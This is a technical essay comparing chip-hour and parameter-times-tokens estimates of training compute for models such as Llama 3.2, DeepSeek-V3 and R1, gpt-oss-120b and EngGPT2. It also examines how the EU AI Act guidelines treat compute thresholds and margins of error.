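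If the card is right, 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens give a 6ND estimate of 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the Commission's figure. The implied utilization is 5%, about a third of Llama 3 8B's, which was the lowest of the seven models compared earlier. Because the card says "up to" 9 trillion tokens, the actual number could be lower, which would widen the gap.

### What the teachers could have added

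Parameters times tokens probably misses some of the work in distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In ordinary pretraining, the student learns only which token came next. In distillation, the teacher gives a score, called a logit, to every token that could have come next, and the student learns to match those scores. Meta first pruned a larger model, which means removing some of its parameters, and then used distillation to recover the lost performance, with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as teachers.

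The teacher reads the same text as the student, but its parameters don't change, so it needs only the forward pass. With N_S parameters in the student and N_T in the teacher, the total for D tokens is

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D + 2 × N_T × D

A teacher three times the size of its student doubles the compute. Llama 3.2 1B had a 70B teacher, which is 57 times its size.

| Work or capacity | FLOP | Ratio to the student's 6ND |
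|---|---|---|
| Training the student on 9 trillion tokens (6ND) | 6.6 × 10²² | 1 |
| The 8B teacher reading all 9 trillion | 1.4 × 10²³ | 2.2 |
| The 70B teacher reading all 9 trillion | 1.26 × 10²⁴ | 19 |
| The Commission's estimate for Model H | 6.5 × 10²³ | 9.8 |
| 370,000 H100-hours at full 16-bit speed | 1.32 × 10²⁴ | 20 |

At 16-bit speeds, the 370,000 hours can't have included a full pass by the 70B teacher. That pass alone would have used 96% of the chips' peak capacity, and training the student would have brought the total to 101%. The 8B teacher would have fit easily, since its pass and the student's training together would have needed 16% utilization, about what Meta got when it trained Llama 3 8B.

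But the model card seems to count the teachers' work separately, in a column for logit generation that lists 86,000 hours for the 1B and 3B models combined. Meta's stated total of 916,000 hours is the sum of those 86,000 hours, 370,000 for the 1B model and 460,000 for the 3B model, so the 370,000 apparently doesn't include logit generation.

The 86,000 H100-hours weren't enough for the 70B teacher to process all the data. At full 16-bit speed, it could have processed 2.2 trillion tokens, a quarter of the data, and at 40% utilization only about 0.9 trillion. An 8-bit format would at most double those figures. With the same hours, the 8B teacher could have processed all the data at 47% utilization, which is high but possible for work without a backward pass. Meta probably used the 70B model's scores on only part of the data, unless it left some of the teachers' hours out of the table.

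Distillation therefore added compute, perhaps more than the student's own training, but it doesn't explain the factor of ten. Even if the chips had generated logits at full 16-bit speed for all 86,000 hours, and all of that work had gone into the 1B model, the total would be only 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over half the Commission's estimate.

#### What filled the 370,000 hours?

Training after pretraining may also account for some of the missed work. Meta says its token counts cover only pretraining data, while its GPU hours are "the total GPU time required for training each model". The final chat model went through several rounds of further training, and in each round Meta had a model write answers and kept the good ones. However, to fill 370,000 hours at 30% utilization, the 1B model would have had to train on about 45 trillion more tokens, five times its pretraining data. A chat model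 is unlikely to have needed that much.

The 3B model has 2.6 times as many parameters as the 1B model but took only 1.24 times as many hours to train. If both models processed the same 9 trillion tokens, each extra billion parameters added about 45,000 hours, which corresponds to an ordinary utilization of 33%. At that rate, a model with no parameters would still take about 314,000 hours, which is the part of the total that doesn't depend on the student's size.

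Any two points fit a straight line, so this is only suggestive, but a large fixed overhead could have several causes. The chips may have spent their time loading stored logits, or waiting for one another at each step, which is the usual problem with small models on large clusters. Both involve very little arithmetic. Or an 8B teacher may have run alongside both students after all, with the separate column covering only the 70B model. In that case, the hours would cover 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP that 6ND leaves out. The model card doesn't provide enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

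In none of these cases is 50% a reasonable utilization for Model H. The Commission's figure mostly measures how long Meta occupied the chips.

#### Inherited weights and written data

If Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 1B, the smaller model started with weights that had already taken about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Counting that training, as Epoch AI does in its database, would bring the total for Llama 3.2 1B to about 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP. This is more than the Commission's estimate, but the added compute comes from training the earlier model and is unrelated to the 370,000 hours.

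Whether to count the training of a teacher is a similar choice. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, treat compute as a single budget to divide between teacher and student, and give separate recipes for a teacher that already exists and one that still needs training. The same student can therefore have a very different total depending on whether the teacher was already available. (The Commission's guidelines leave the teacher's own training out.)

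A teacher can also write the training text instead of scoring it. Each token it writes takes about 2N_T operations, whether or not the developer keeps the answer. If a 70B model writes ten answers for every one that goes into the training data, each token kept requires 1.4 trillion operations to produce, about 190 times as many as training a 1.23-billion-parameter student on it.

D, the token count, includes only the tokens that remain, and it counts them the same way as text copied from a website, so it leaves out the compute the teacher model used to generate them. If the teacher ran on another company's chips, the chip-hours would leave out that compute too, and the two estimates could still agree perfectly.

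### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, and a program or another model scores them. Training then updates the weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Generating an answer takes only forward passes, about 2N operations per token. Training on it takes the usual 6N, so a token that the model both generates and learns from takes about 8N. A token that is generated but not used for training takes about 2N, and a scoring model adds more operations. Estimating the total requires the number of tokens in each group, which developers rarely publish.

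The hardware method has a different problem, because chips generate text slowly. During pretraining, the whole text is known in advance, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once and use each parameter they fetch from memory for all of them. When a model generates text, it has to finish each token before starting the next, so each fetch is used for only one token per answer in progress, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. Answers also vary in length, so some chips finish early and wait for the rest.

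*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare breakdown of utilization by phase. EngGPT2 is an Italian mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on A100s.

| Phase | GPU-hours | MFU | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Training on longer texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Mid-training (reasoning and curated data) | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
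| Post-training (fine-tuning and alignment) | 4,000 | about 8% on average | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

The last percentage is calculated from the hours and the FLOP. Ciarfaglia and colleagues say only that utilization in post-training varied a lot and stayed well below 10%, which they attribute to text generation, frequent synchronization, pauses for evaluation and small batches. Applying the pretraining figure of 21% to the post-training hours would overestimate that phase's compute by a factor of 2.6. That error hardly matters for EngGPT2's total, because post-training took less than 2% of the hours, but it would be serious for a model that spent half its hours on reinforcement learning.

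Reinforcement learning has no agreed default utilization. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilization for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, but its appendix gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning. Across those two ranges, the same number of reinforcement learning chip-hours could represent anywhere from 1% to 20% of peak compute, a twentyfold range.

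#### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. When R1 came out in January 2025, DeepSeek hadn't said how much compute this took, so Epoch AI estimated it from the number of training steps, the length of the answers and the number of answers per step, which it guessed from DeepSeek's earlier work. It estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, the first version, generated 2 trillion tokens and took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

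That estimate also uses 8 operations per active parameter, but the breakdown is different. DeepSeek's attention design needs an unusually large amount of compute to generate text, so Epoch AI allowed 4 operations for generating each token and 4 for the backward pass.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later reported that training R1-Zero took 512 H800s about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Even at full 16-bit speed, those chips could have executed only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the estimate was at least 1.7 times too high if DeepSeek used 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could have reached the estimate, but only at 84% utilization, which isn't believable for this kind of work. At 5–20% of the 16-bit peak, the hours correspond to 1.8 × 10²² to 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 60 to 240 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

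Epoch AI had named the number of answers per step as its biggest uncertainty and warned that the true figure might be half its estimate. The chip-hours now suggest that it was even smaller. The hardware method is most useful for this kind of check. The chip-hours weren't enough to calculate a precise total, but they were enough to rule out an estimate that looked reasonable based on the architecture.

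The other steps took less time. Training R1 used the same 512 chips for about 80 hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. All the steps together took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of the 2.66 million that Epoch AI calculates for V3's pretraining. If they ran at 10% utilization, their share in FLOP would be about 1.6%. Chip-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, and 6ND with the pretraining tokens leaves it out.

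Reinforcement learning takes a larger share of a project's chip time when developers start from someone else's model. *Glasseek* (2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter model to search for information. Fine-tuning on examples took about 240 GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning took about 1,536. The model wrote 12,800 answers over 100 reinforcement learning steps, at about 7 GPU-minutes each, including the training. An estimate based only on the size of the fine-tuning data would miss most of the project's chip time.

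### gpt-oss-120b: hours without tokens

The most tempting case for working backwards from chip-hours is gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 5.13 billion active parameters and 2.1 million H100-hours, but describes the data only as "trillions of tokens". It looks as though you could put the hours into one formula and get the missing token count out of the other:

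D = chip-seconds × peak speed × utilization ÷ 6N

| Assumed utilization | FLOP | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 16-bit peak | 3.7 × 10²³ | 12 trillion |
| 15% of the 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 36 trillion |
| 40% of the 16-bit peak | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 97 trillion |
| 40% of the 8-bit peak | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 194 trillion |

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so even the second row would be a lot of data. If either of the last two rows were right, gpt-oss-120b would be one of the most heavily trained models for its size that anyone has described. But the model card doesn't rule out the first row, and it doesn't give the number format OpenAI used in pretraining.

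It is also unclear whether the 2.1 million hours cover only pretraining. OpenAI reports them under the heading "Pretraining" and gives no hours for reinforcement learning in the next section, which suggests that they do. But it describes them as hours for "the training run for gpt-oss-120b", which could mean all of the training. If half the hours went to reinforcement learning, the token counts in the table would fall by half.

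Distillation complicates the calculation further. Agarwal, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say in the card's abstract that training used large-scale distillation as well as reinforcement learning. They don't identify the teacher or say whether it scored text, wrote it or did both. If a teacher with 50 billion active parameters scored every pretraining token on the same chips, it would use 100 billion operations per token, compared with 31 billion for training the student. The 97 trillion tokens in the third row would then fall to 23 trillion.

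OpenAI says gpt-oss-20b needed "almost 10x fewer" hours than gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model has 3.61 billion active parameters, so with the same data and utilization it should have needed about 70% as many hours. Either OpenAI trained it on roughly a seventh of the tokens or at a much higher utilization, or the larger model's hours include work that the smaller one didn't need. Any token count calculated from the larger model's 2.1 million hours depends on which of these explanations is assumed.

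The hours do provide an upper limit on the work done, of whatever kind. At full speed, 2.1 million H100-hours come to 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit.

### Diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right. During training, a diffusion language model is given text with some tokens hidden and learns to fill them in, using the words on both sides of each gap. When it writes, it can fill in several tokens at once.

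Kuiper and Bagheri (2026), in *BYOD*, needed training hours for several models of this kind to compare their costs. Where a paper gave no hours, they estimated them by dividing 6ND by the speed of an H100 at 40% utilization. They tested this calculation on two models with published hours.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted GPU-hours | Reported GPU-hours | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
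| LLaDA | 8B | 2.3 trillion | 77,519 | 130,000 | 23.9% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | 7B | 1.31 billion | 123 | 768 | 6.4% |

LLaDA took 1.7 times as long to train as predicted, mainly because the prediction assumed 40% utilization, which was too optimistic. Llama 3.1 8B, whose architecture LLaDA follows, had an implied utilization of only 14% on almost the same chip, lower than LLaDA's. LLaDA's training objective may have little to do with the overrun. Hiding tokens doesn't reduce the work, because the model still runs a forward and a backward pass over the whole text, so 6 operations per parameter per token remains about right.

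A diffusion model attends to tokens in both directions, so its chips can't skip half of the attention grid, as causal masking allows in a left-to-right model. Counting the whole grid is therefore correct, and 6ND leaves out more attention work than it would for a left-to-right model of the same shape.

Fast-dLLM v2 is a clearer case of missed work. Its developers converted an existing left-to-right model with a short training run on 64 A100s. According to Kuiper and Bagheri, the training uses an unusual attention pattern, and each sequence joins a clean copy of the text to a copy with hidden tokens. If the 1.31 billion tokens count the text once, the chips processed twice as many positions, and the implied utilization rises from 6.4% to about 13%.

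The training also uses pairs of complementary masks, where each mask hides the tokens the other leaves visible. If every text went through the model once with each mask, the work would double again and the figure would reach about 26%, close to LLaDA's. This second doubling depends on a guess about how the developers counted their tokens. The run lasted only 12 hours, so start-up time could have affected the figure more than it would in a longer run.

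Kuiper and Bagheri warn against reading too much into implied utilizations like 6.4%. They call such a figure a "calibration diagnostic" and stress that nobody measured it on the hardware. The chips that trained Fast-dLLM v2 may have been reasonably busy with operations that 6ND leaves out. The 5% for Llama 3.2 1B needs the same caution.

iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA, was trained on 12 trillion tokens. The 404,449 GPU-hours listed for it can't serve as another test because they were calculated from 6ND (six times parameters times tokens), as were the hours for Qwen3-8B.

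6ND overestimates the compute used by Kuiper and Bagheri's method, which converts an existing model by adding small adapters (extra sets of weights) and training only those. In the Llama version, the adapters make up 436 million of 8.47 billion parameters. The backward pass still carries the error through the frozen layers, but it doesn't calculate how to change their weights. That saves one of the two backward multiplications for about 95% of the parameters, so training takes about 4.1 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. Using all the parameters in 6ND would overestimate the compute by almost half, while using only the trainable ones would make the estimate about 13 times too low.

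## Which estimate counts under European Union rules?

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's legal duties can depend on an estimate of training compute. The European Commission lets developers use the hardware-based method, the architecture-based method, or any other, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30%. It also defines what they should count, which resolves some of the discrepancies between the two methods.

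These rules appear in the same document as the Model H estimate, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025). The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

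The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the rules for these models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026. The year is probably a mistake for 2025, because the day and month match those of the original guidelines. If the Commission did issue a revision that day, some details below may have changed.

### The thresholds

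The lower threshold is 10²³ FLOP. The Commission generally treats a model trained with more compute than this as a general-purpose AI model if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act itself sets the upper threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a model above that threshold poses "systemic risk", so the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence.

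The lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is more flexible. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model below it can still qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The draft guidelines had proposed 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which non-commercial groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

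The two thresholds also use different counts, so a single model can have two correct totals. For the 10²³ threshold, a developer counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the compute used to generate training data.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Estimating the two amounts by different methods could change the result. Suppose the true share is 25%. If the company's chip-hour estimate of its own compute is 1.5 times too high, while the 6ND estimate for the original model is accurate, the share would appear to be 37.5%, which is above the threshold.

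### What developers have to count

For the upper threshold, the biggest addition to 6ND is likely to be the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning model-generated text. If the data isn't public, the developer must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for rejected samples. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100.

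A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has a 6ND estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the upper threshold. If another model of the same size generated 1 trillion of those tokens, and the developer kept one sample in ten, that model generated 10 trillion tokens in all. At 2 operations per parameter per token, this adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. But developers don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. On a plain reading, this developer could get back under the threshold by publishing the data, without changing the model.

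| Cause of a gap | The Commission's rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Developers needn't count it | It returns if they use HFU |
| Downtime | Utilization is an average over the whole time of use | A speed from steady running still gives too high a total |
| Failed experiments and evaluations | Developers needn't count them | They still have to separate these hours from the final run's |
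| Steps discarded after a crash | No specific rule | Whether they count |
| Attention | No exemption | 6ND leaves it out |
| Distillation | Developers needn't count the teacher's training | Whether running the teacher counts toward 10²³ |
| Inherited weights | The training behind them counts toward 10²⁵ | Whether it also counts toward 10²³ |
| Number format | Every operation counts equally | Which peak speed to use |

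The exclusions are optional, because the Commission lists compute that "need not be included" but doesn't forbid including it. If a training run requires 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP without counting repeated computation, and it repeats every forward pass, two developers with identical runs could report 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer near the threshold has a reason to report the lower figure.

Discarded steps are harder to classify. When the OPT-175B team returned to an earlier checkpoint, the discarded steps had already updated the model's parameters, but those updates were lost. The Commission counts rejected samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones. That reasoning doesn't apply to steps lost to a hardware failure, so developers can probably leave them out.

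The rules for earlier models can also conflict. Training a teacher model doesn't count toward the new model's compute, but training the weights that the new model inherits does. If a developer prunes a large model and then uses the original as the teacher, as Meta may have done for Llama 3.2 1B, one rule excludes the original's training and the other includes it. The natural reading is that it counts, because the new model contains some of the original's weights.

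The Commission's version of 6ND multiplies by the "total number of model parameters". The Commission limits the formula to dense models, for which this is correct, but gives no worked example for a mixture-of-experts model. A developer who overlooked the limit and applied the formula to Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model, would get 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10²⁴, which would put the model well above the upper threshold instead of well below it.

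### What does "GPU utilisation" mean?

The Commission's hardware formula is the usual one. It describes the utilization term as the average "GPU utilisation" over the duration of use, without specifying MFU or HFU. (Monitoring software often uses the same phrase for the share of time a chip is doing anything at all, which can be close to 100%.)

Averaging utilization over the whole training run accounts for downtime. PaLM's published utilization of 46% would not qualify as such an average, because the 6ND compute estimate and the chip-hours imply about 30%. A developer following the EU text would have to adjust for this difference.

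Choosing between MFU and HFU is a bigger problem. Developers usually calculate MFU from the architecture, so a hardware-based estimate that uses it reproduces the architecture-based count, perhaps with attention added. HFU includes recomputation, which developers are allowed to leave out. To do so, they would need to know how much of the forward pass they repeated and subtract it.

The Commission's worked examples don't help, because both hardware-based ones assume 50% utilization. The estimate for Model B, the image generator, is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10²³, exactly the lower threshold. Assuming 30% utilization would give 6.5 × 10²² FLOP.

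### An error in footnote 13

The Commission limits 6ND to "large" dense models so that developers can ignore attention. Footnote 13 defines a model as large if it has significantly more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Almost any language model meets that condition. The smallest Pythia model has 70 million parameters, so its context would have to reach 840 million tokens before a twelfth of the token count equaled the parameter count.

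The condition should refer to the model's width, h. With causal masking, attention's share for a sequence of s tokens is half of the s/(6h) given earlier:

attention ÷ 6N ≈ s ÷ 12h

Attention therefore accounts for little of the compute when the model's width is much larger than a twelfth of the sequence length, which is the comparison Kaplan and colleagues made. The Commission cites their paper for the formula but seems to have replaced the width with the parameter count. The footnote also refers readers to footnote 16, but the last footnote is number 14.

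Llama 3.1 405B's width is 24 times a twelfth of the sequence length at 8,192 tokens, but only 1.5 times at 131,072 tokens, where attention is too large to ignore. Yet the formula 6ND would pass the footnote's test at both lengths, because the model's 405 billion parameters far exceed a twelfth of either.

This matters little for a run that uses long sequences only briefly, but a developer that trained mostly on very long sequences could follow the footnote and still report a figure far outside the 30% margin.

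### How much does a 30% margin allow?

The Commission measures the margin as a share of the reported estimate. If a developer reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, the true total should lie between 2.7 × 10²⁵ and 4.9 × 10²⁵. (Austria's regulator RTR uses about the same figure for the model, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade-press article.) The hardware-based estimates at 30% and 40% utilization, 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 4.4 × 10²⁵, also fall within this range, all of which is above the upper threshold of 10²⁵. Meta's chip-hours would put the model below that threshold only if average utilization were under about 9%, so the choice of method does not affect its classification.

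Because of the margin, a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ can meet the Commission's standard even when the true total is on the other side of the threshold. The guidelines don't cover what a developer should do if two reasonable estimates fall on opposite sides.

Because the margin is a share of the estimate, an acceptable estimate can be as high as 1.43 times the true total or as low as 0.77 times. Two acceptable estimates of the same run could therefore differ by a factor of almost 1.9, more than the largest gap Epoch AI found in its small comparison. Many of the gaps in earlier sections would still fall outside the margin. The table treats 6ND as the true total, although it is only an approximation.

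| Hardware-based estimate | Ratio to 6ND | Error, as a share of the estimate | Within 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, at 30% utilization | 0.87 | 15% | Yes |
| T5, at its measured speed | 1.23 | 19% | Yes |
| OPT-175B over 56 days, at 30% | 1.43 | 30% | Borderline |
| BLOOM, at its published speed | 1.51 | 34% | No |
| PaLM, at its published MFU | 1.51 | 34% | No |
| Beam, at its steady MFU | 1.64 | 39% | No |
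| Llama 3 8B, at 30% | 1.93 | 48% | No |

Four of the seven models compared earlier are within the margin at an assumed utilization of 30%, and a different set of four is within it at 40%. Model H is far outside the margin, and its two estimates fall on either side of 10²³.

Full recomputation makes a hardware-based estimate a third too high, which is an error of 25% of the reported figure. A developer who mistakenly used HFU could therefore stay within the permitted margin, but would have little room for any other error.

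The Commission expects developers to make their first estimate before the main run begins, based on the chips they have set aside, so they have to forecast utilization. Once training is under way, they should know their utilization better than any outsider does. A developer whose first estimate is below 10²⁵ has to keep tracking its compute, including any later training of the same model.

### EngGPT2: one developer's classification

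Engineering Group, the Italian company behind EngGPT2, published its own classification of the model in 2026. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report about 250,000 A100-hours and a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. They calculated the total by multiplying the hours in each phase by the measured utilization. They conclude that EngGPT2 is a general-purpose AI model without systemic risk because its compute is well below 10²⁵ FLOP.

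They don't mention the 10²³ threshold, although their total is below that too. The compute figure therefore doesn't support calling EngGPT2 a general-purpose model. The label may still be right, since the model can chat, write code and solve mathematical problems in more than one language, and the Commission allows for general-purpose models below the threshold. Under the draft threshold of 10²², the compute alone would have been enough to support the label.

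Pretraining used 2.5 trillion tokens and 3 billion active parameters, so 6ND is 4.5 × 10²² FLOP. The hardware-based figure for the same phase is 5.5 × 10²², 1.23 times as much. The training step count and batch sizes suggest slightly more data, 2.62 trillion tokens, which would reduce the ratio to 1.18.

Attention can explain the rest of the gap. The team trained with Megatron, whose formula counts the whole attention grid. EngGPT2 has 24 layers, and its published share of active parameters, 20.27%, is consistent with an attention width of 4,096. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, counting the grid adds 4.8 billion operations per token to the 18 billion in 6N. This raises the architecture-based estimate to between 5.7 × 10²² and 6.0 × 10²², slightly above the hardware-based one.

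This agreement isn't independent evidence of the total, because the 21% utilization probably came from Megatron's own operation count. The 235,000 chip-hours reported for pretraining may also be incomplete. Eight days on 256 chips and 15 days on 512 come to nearly the same figure, about 233,000, and Ciarfaglia and colleagues say the eight days exclude overheads.

An outsider with less information could easily have put EngGPT2 on the other side of the lower threshold:

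| Method | FLOP | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND for pretraining, active parameters | 4.5 × 10²² | No |
| The developer's total for all phases | 5.7 × 10²² | No |
| All chip-hours at 30% utilization | 8.5 × 10²² | No |
| All chip-hours at 50%, as in the Commission's examples | 1.4 × 10²³ | Yes |
| 6ND for pretraining, total parameters | 2.4 × 10²³ | Yes |

The developer's figure is the most credible of the five. It covers every phase and uses the low utilization measured in the later phases. Its 30% margin gives a range of 4.0 × 10²² to 7.4 × 10²², all below the threshold.

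### Can the Commission check a developer's figure?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends counting everything that directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model, unless clear criteria justify an exclusion. The checks it discusses include testing whether the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates agree, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large computing clusters.

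The Commission doesn't require developers to calculate compute both ways, so a single 6ND calculation with an explanation could be enough. A developer whose model reaches the upper threshold must report the total to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate, including any approximations. More generally, the Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

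To compare the methods, the Commission would also need chip-hours from records and a measure of utilization that didn't come from the architecture. Its AI Office can request technical documentation covering computing resources and energy use. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these aren't enough. Developers submit their notifications through a confidential system, so outside researchers can't use them to check the compute totals.

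## Does an unexplained gap mean an error or undisclosed training?

A gap between the two estimates can show on its own that a figure is wrong, but not that a developer hid some of its training. Lost time, discarded steps, recomputation and attention all lower implied utilization. Almost nothing raises it except training that needs fewer than 6 operations per parameter, as with adapters. If implied utilization is higher than chips can reach, one of the inputs must be wrong. If it is low, undisclosed training could be the cause, but there are also many innocent explanations.

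### How high is too high?

An implied utilization above 100% means that the peak speed or the operation count is wrong. The mistake may be the outside estimator's, such as using total instead of active parameters, so it makes sense to check the estimate's conventions before blaming the developer.

The practical limit on hardware utilization is well below 100%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, cites 794.5 TFLOP/s as the most an H100 can achieve when multiplying matrices. That is 80% of its 16-bit peak, and a real run also loses time waiting for other chips. The paper's runs averaged 558 TFLOP/s per chip on 128 H100s, or 56% of peak. Korthikanti and colleagues at NVIDIA reached 54% on 2,240 A100s.

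Suppose Meta had reported 16 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B instead of 30.84 million. The implied utilization would be 67%, higher than either of those measurements. That would probably mean Meta had left out some hours or overstated the number of tokens, but the percentage wouldn't show which, or whether Meta did it on purpose.

A very low implied utilization can also reveal a mistake. One of the test statements in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written research, gives DeepSeek-V3's training time as "2,788M" GPU-hours instead of the correct 2.788M. At 2.8 billion hours, utilization would be 0.03%, and the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used would have needed about 155 years.

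A suspiciously exact utilization percentage can also be a sign that the training hours were calculated from 6ND. In a table by Kuiper and Bagheri, the hours for Efficient-DLM (8 billion parameters, 500 billion training tokens) imply a utilization of 40.0% because they calculated the hours this way, as they did for iLLaDA.

For a long run on H100s in a 16-bit format, a rough guide is:

| Implied utilization | Most likely meaning |
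|---|---|
| Over 80% | An input is wrong, or the peak speed is for the wrong format |
| 56–80% | The hours are understated or the tokens overstated |
| 30–56% | Nothing looks wrong, though both totals could be incomplete |
| 5–30% | Inefficiency, downtime, uncounted work or undisclosed training |
| Under 5% | The hours cover a whole project, or there is a mistake in the units |

### Why a low figure settles so little

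If the reported hours include training that the developer didn't disclose, its size is

undisclosed compute = chip-seconds × peak speed × (actual utilization − implied utilization)

The actual utilization is the share of peak speed spent on training of any kind, averaged over all the reported hours, with operations counted as in 6ND. An outsider can often find every other term, but rarely this one. Using a published MFU instead usually makes the result too large, because MFU may include attention operations and often covers only the hours when training ran well.

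Reflection's Beam shows how large that error can be. Its steady MFU was 21%, but its implied utilization was 12.8%. Over all its chip-hours, the difference is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost two-thirds of the model's 6ND. Reflection's records show that restarts, slow recoveries and other work on the cluster account for nearly all of it. Without those records, the difference might look like a second, undisclosed training run.

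A small gap doesn't rule out undisclosed training. If a developer leaves a run out of both the reported training hours and token count, the two estimates agree just as closely.

### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for the full training. The H800 is the version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training would cost $5.576 million. That figure became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and NVIDIA's share price fell by about 17%.

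Many people doubted DeepSeek's account of its training. McKenna (2025) collected some of their reasons in a *Fortune* article, *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't admit it because of US export controls. Elon Musk agreed. Ted Mortonson of the investment firm Baird doubted that DeepSeek could have built the model with H800s. The investor Gavin Baker objected to treating $6 million as the price of R1, because the figure left out earlier research.

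Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper chips. They stressed that this isn't the same as 50,000 H100s, because the Hopper generation also includes the H800 and the H20. They put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. They accepted the $6 million as the GPU cost of the pretraining run, but said this was only a small part of the model's cost.

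None of these objections included a different figure for the run's GPU-hours. A large fleet is consistent with DeepSeek's figure, since 50,000 chips would supply 2.788 million GPU-hours in about 56 hours. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek says it used would be about 4% of such a fleet.

#### The arithmetic

Pretraining took 2.664 million of the hours. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, 6ND is 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the implied utilization is

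3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 34.6%

This is almost the same as the 34.5% for Llama 3.1 405B. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that Meta's model took 11 times as many GPU-hours on a similar amount of text. Meta's model also has 11 times as many active parameters. DeepSeek's GPU-hours look surprisingly low only when compared with V3's 671 billion total parameters instead of the 37 billion it uses for each token.

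Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs, and thought the reported chip-hours were, if anything, high for this kind of model. It calculated a utilization of 23% against the 8-bit peak and explained why a higher figure would be hard to reach. In each of 58 layers, the chips send a list of 7,168 numbers for every token to eight experts, most of them on other chips. Sending the total of about 10²⁰ bytes at 50 gigabytes per second per chip would take about 11 days, and this counts only the data sent to the experts in the forward pass. With the data sent back and the backward pass included, communication alone could have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided this by sending data while the chips calculated and by keeping more of the traffic on the faster links within each machine.

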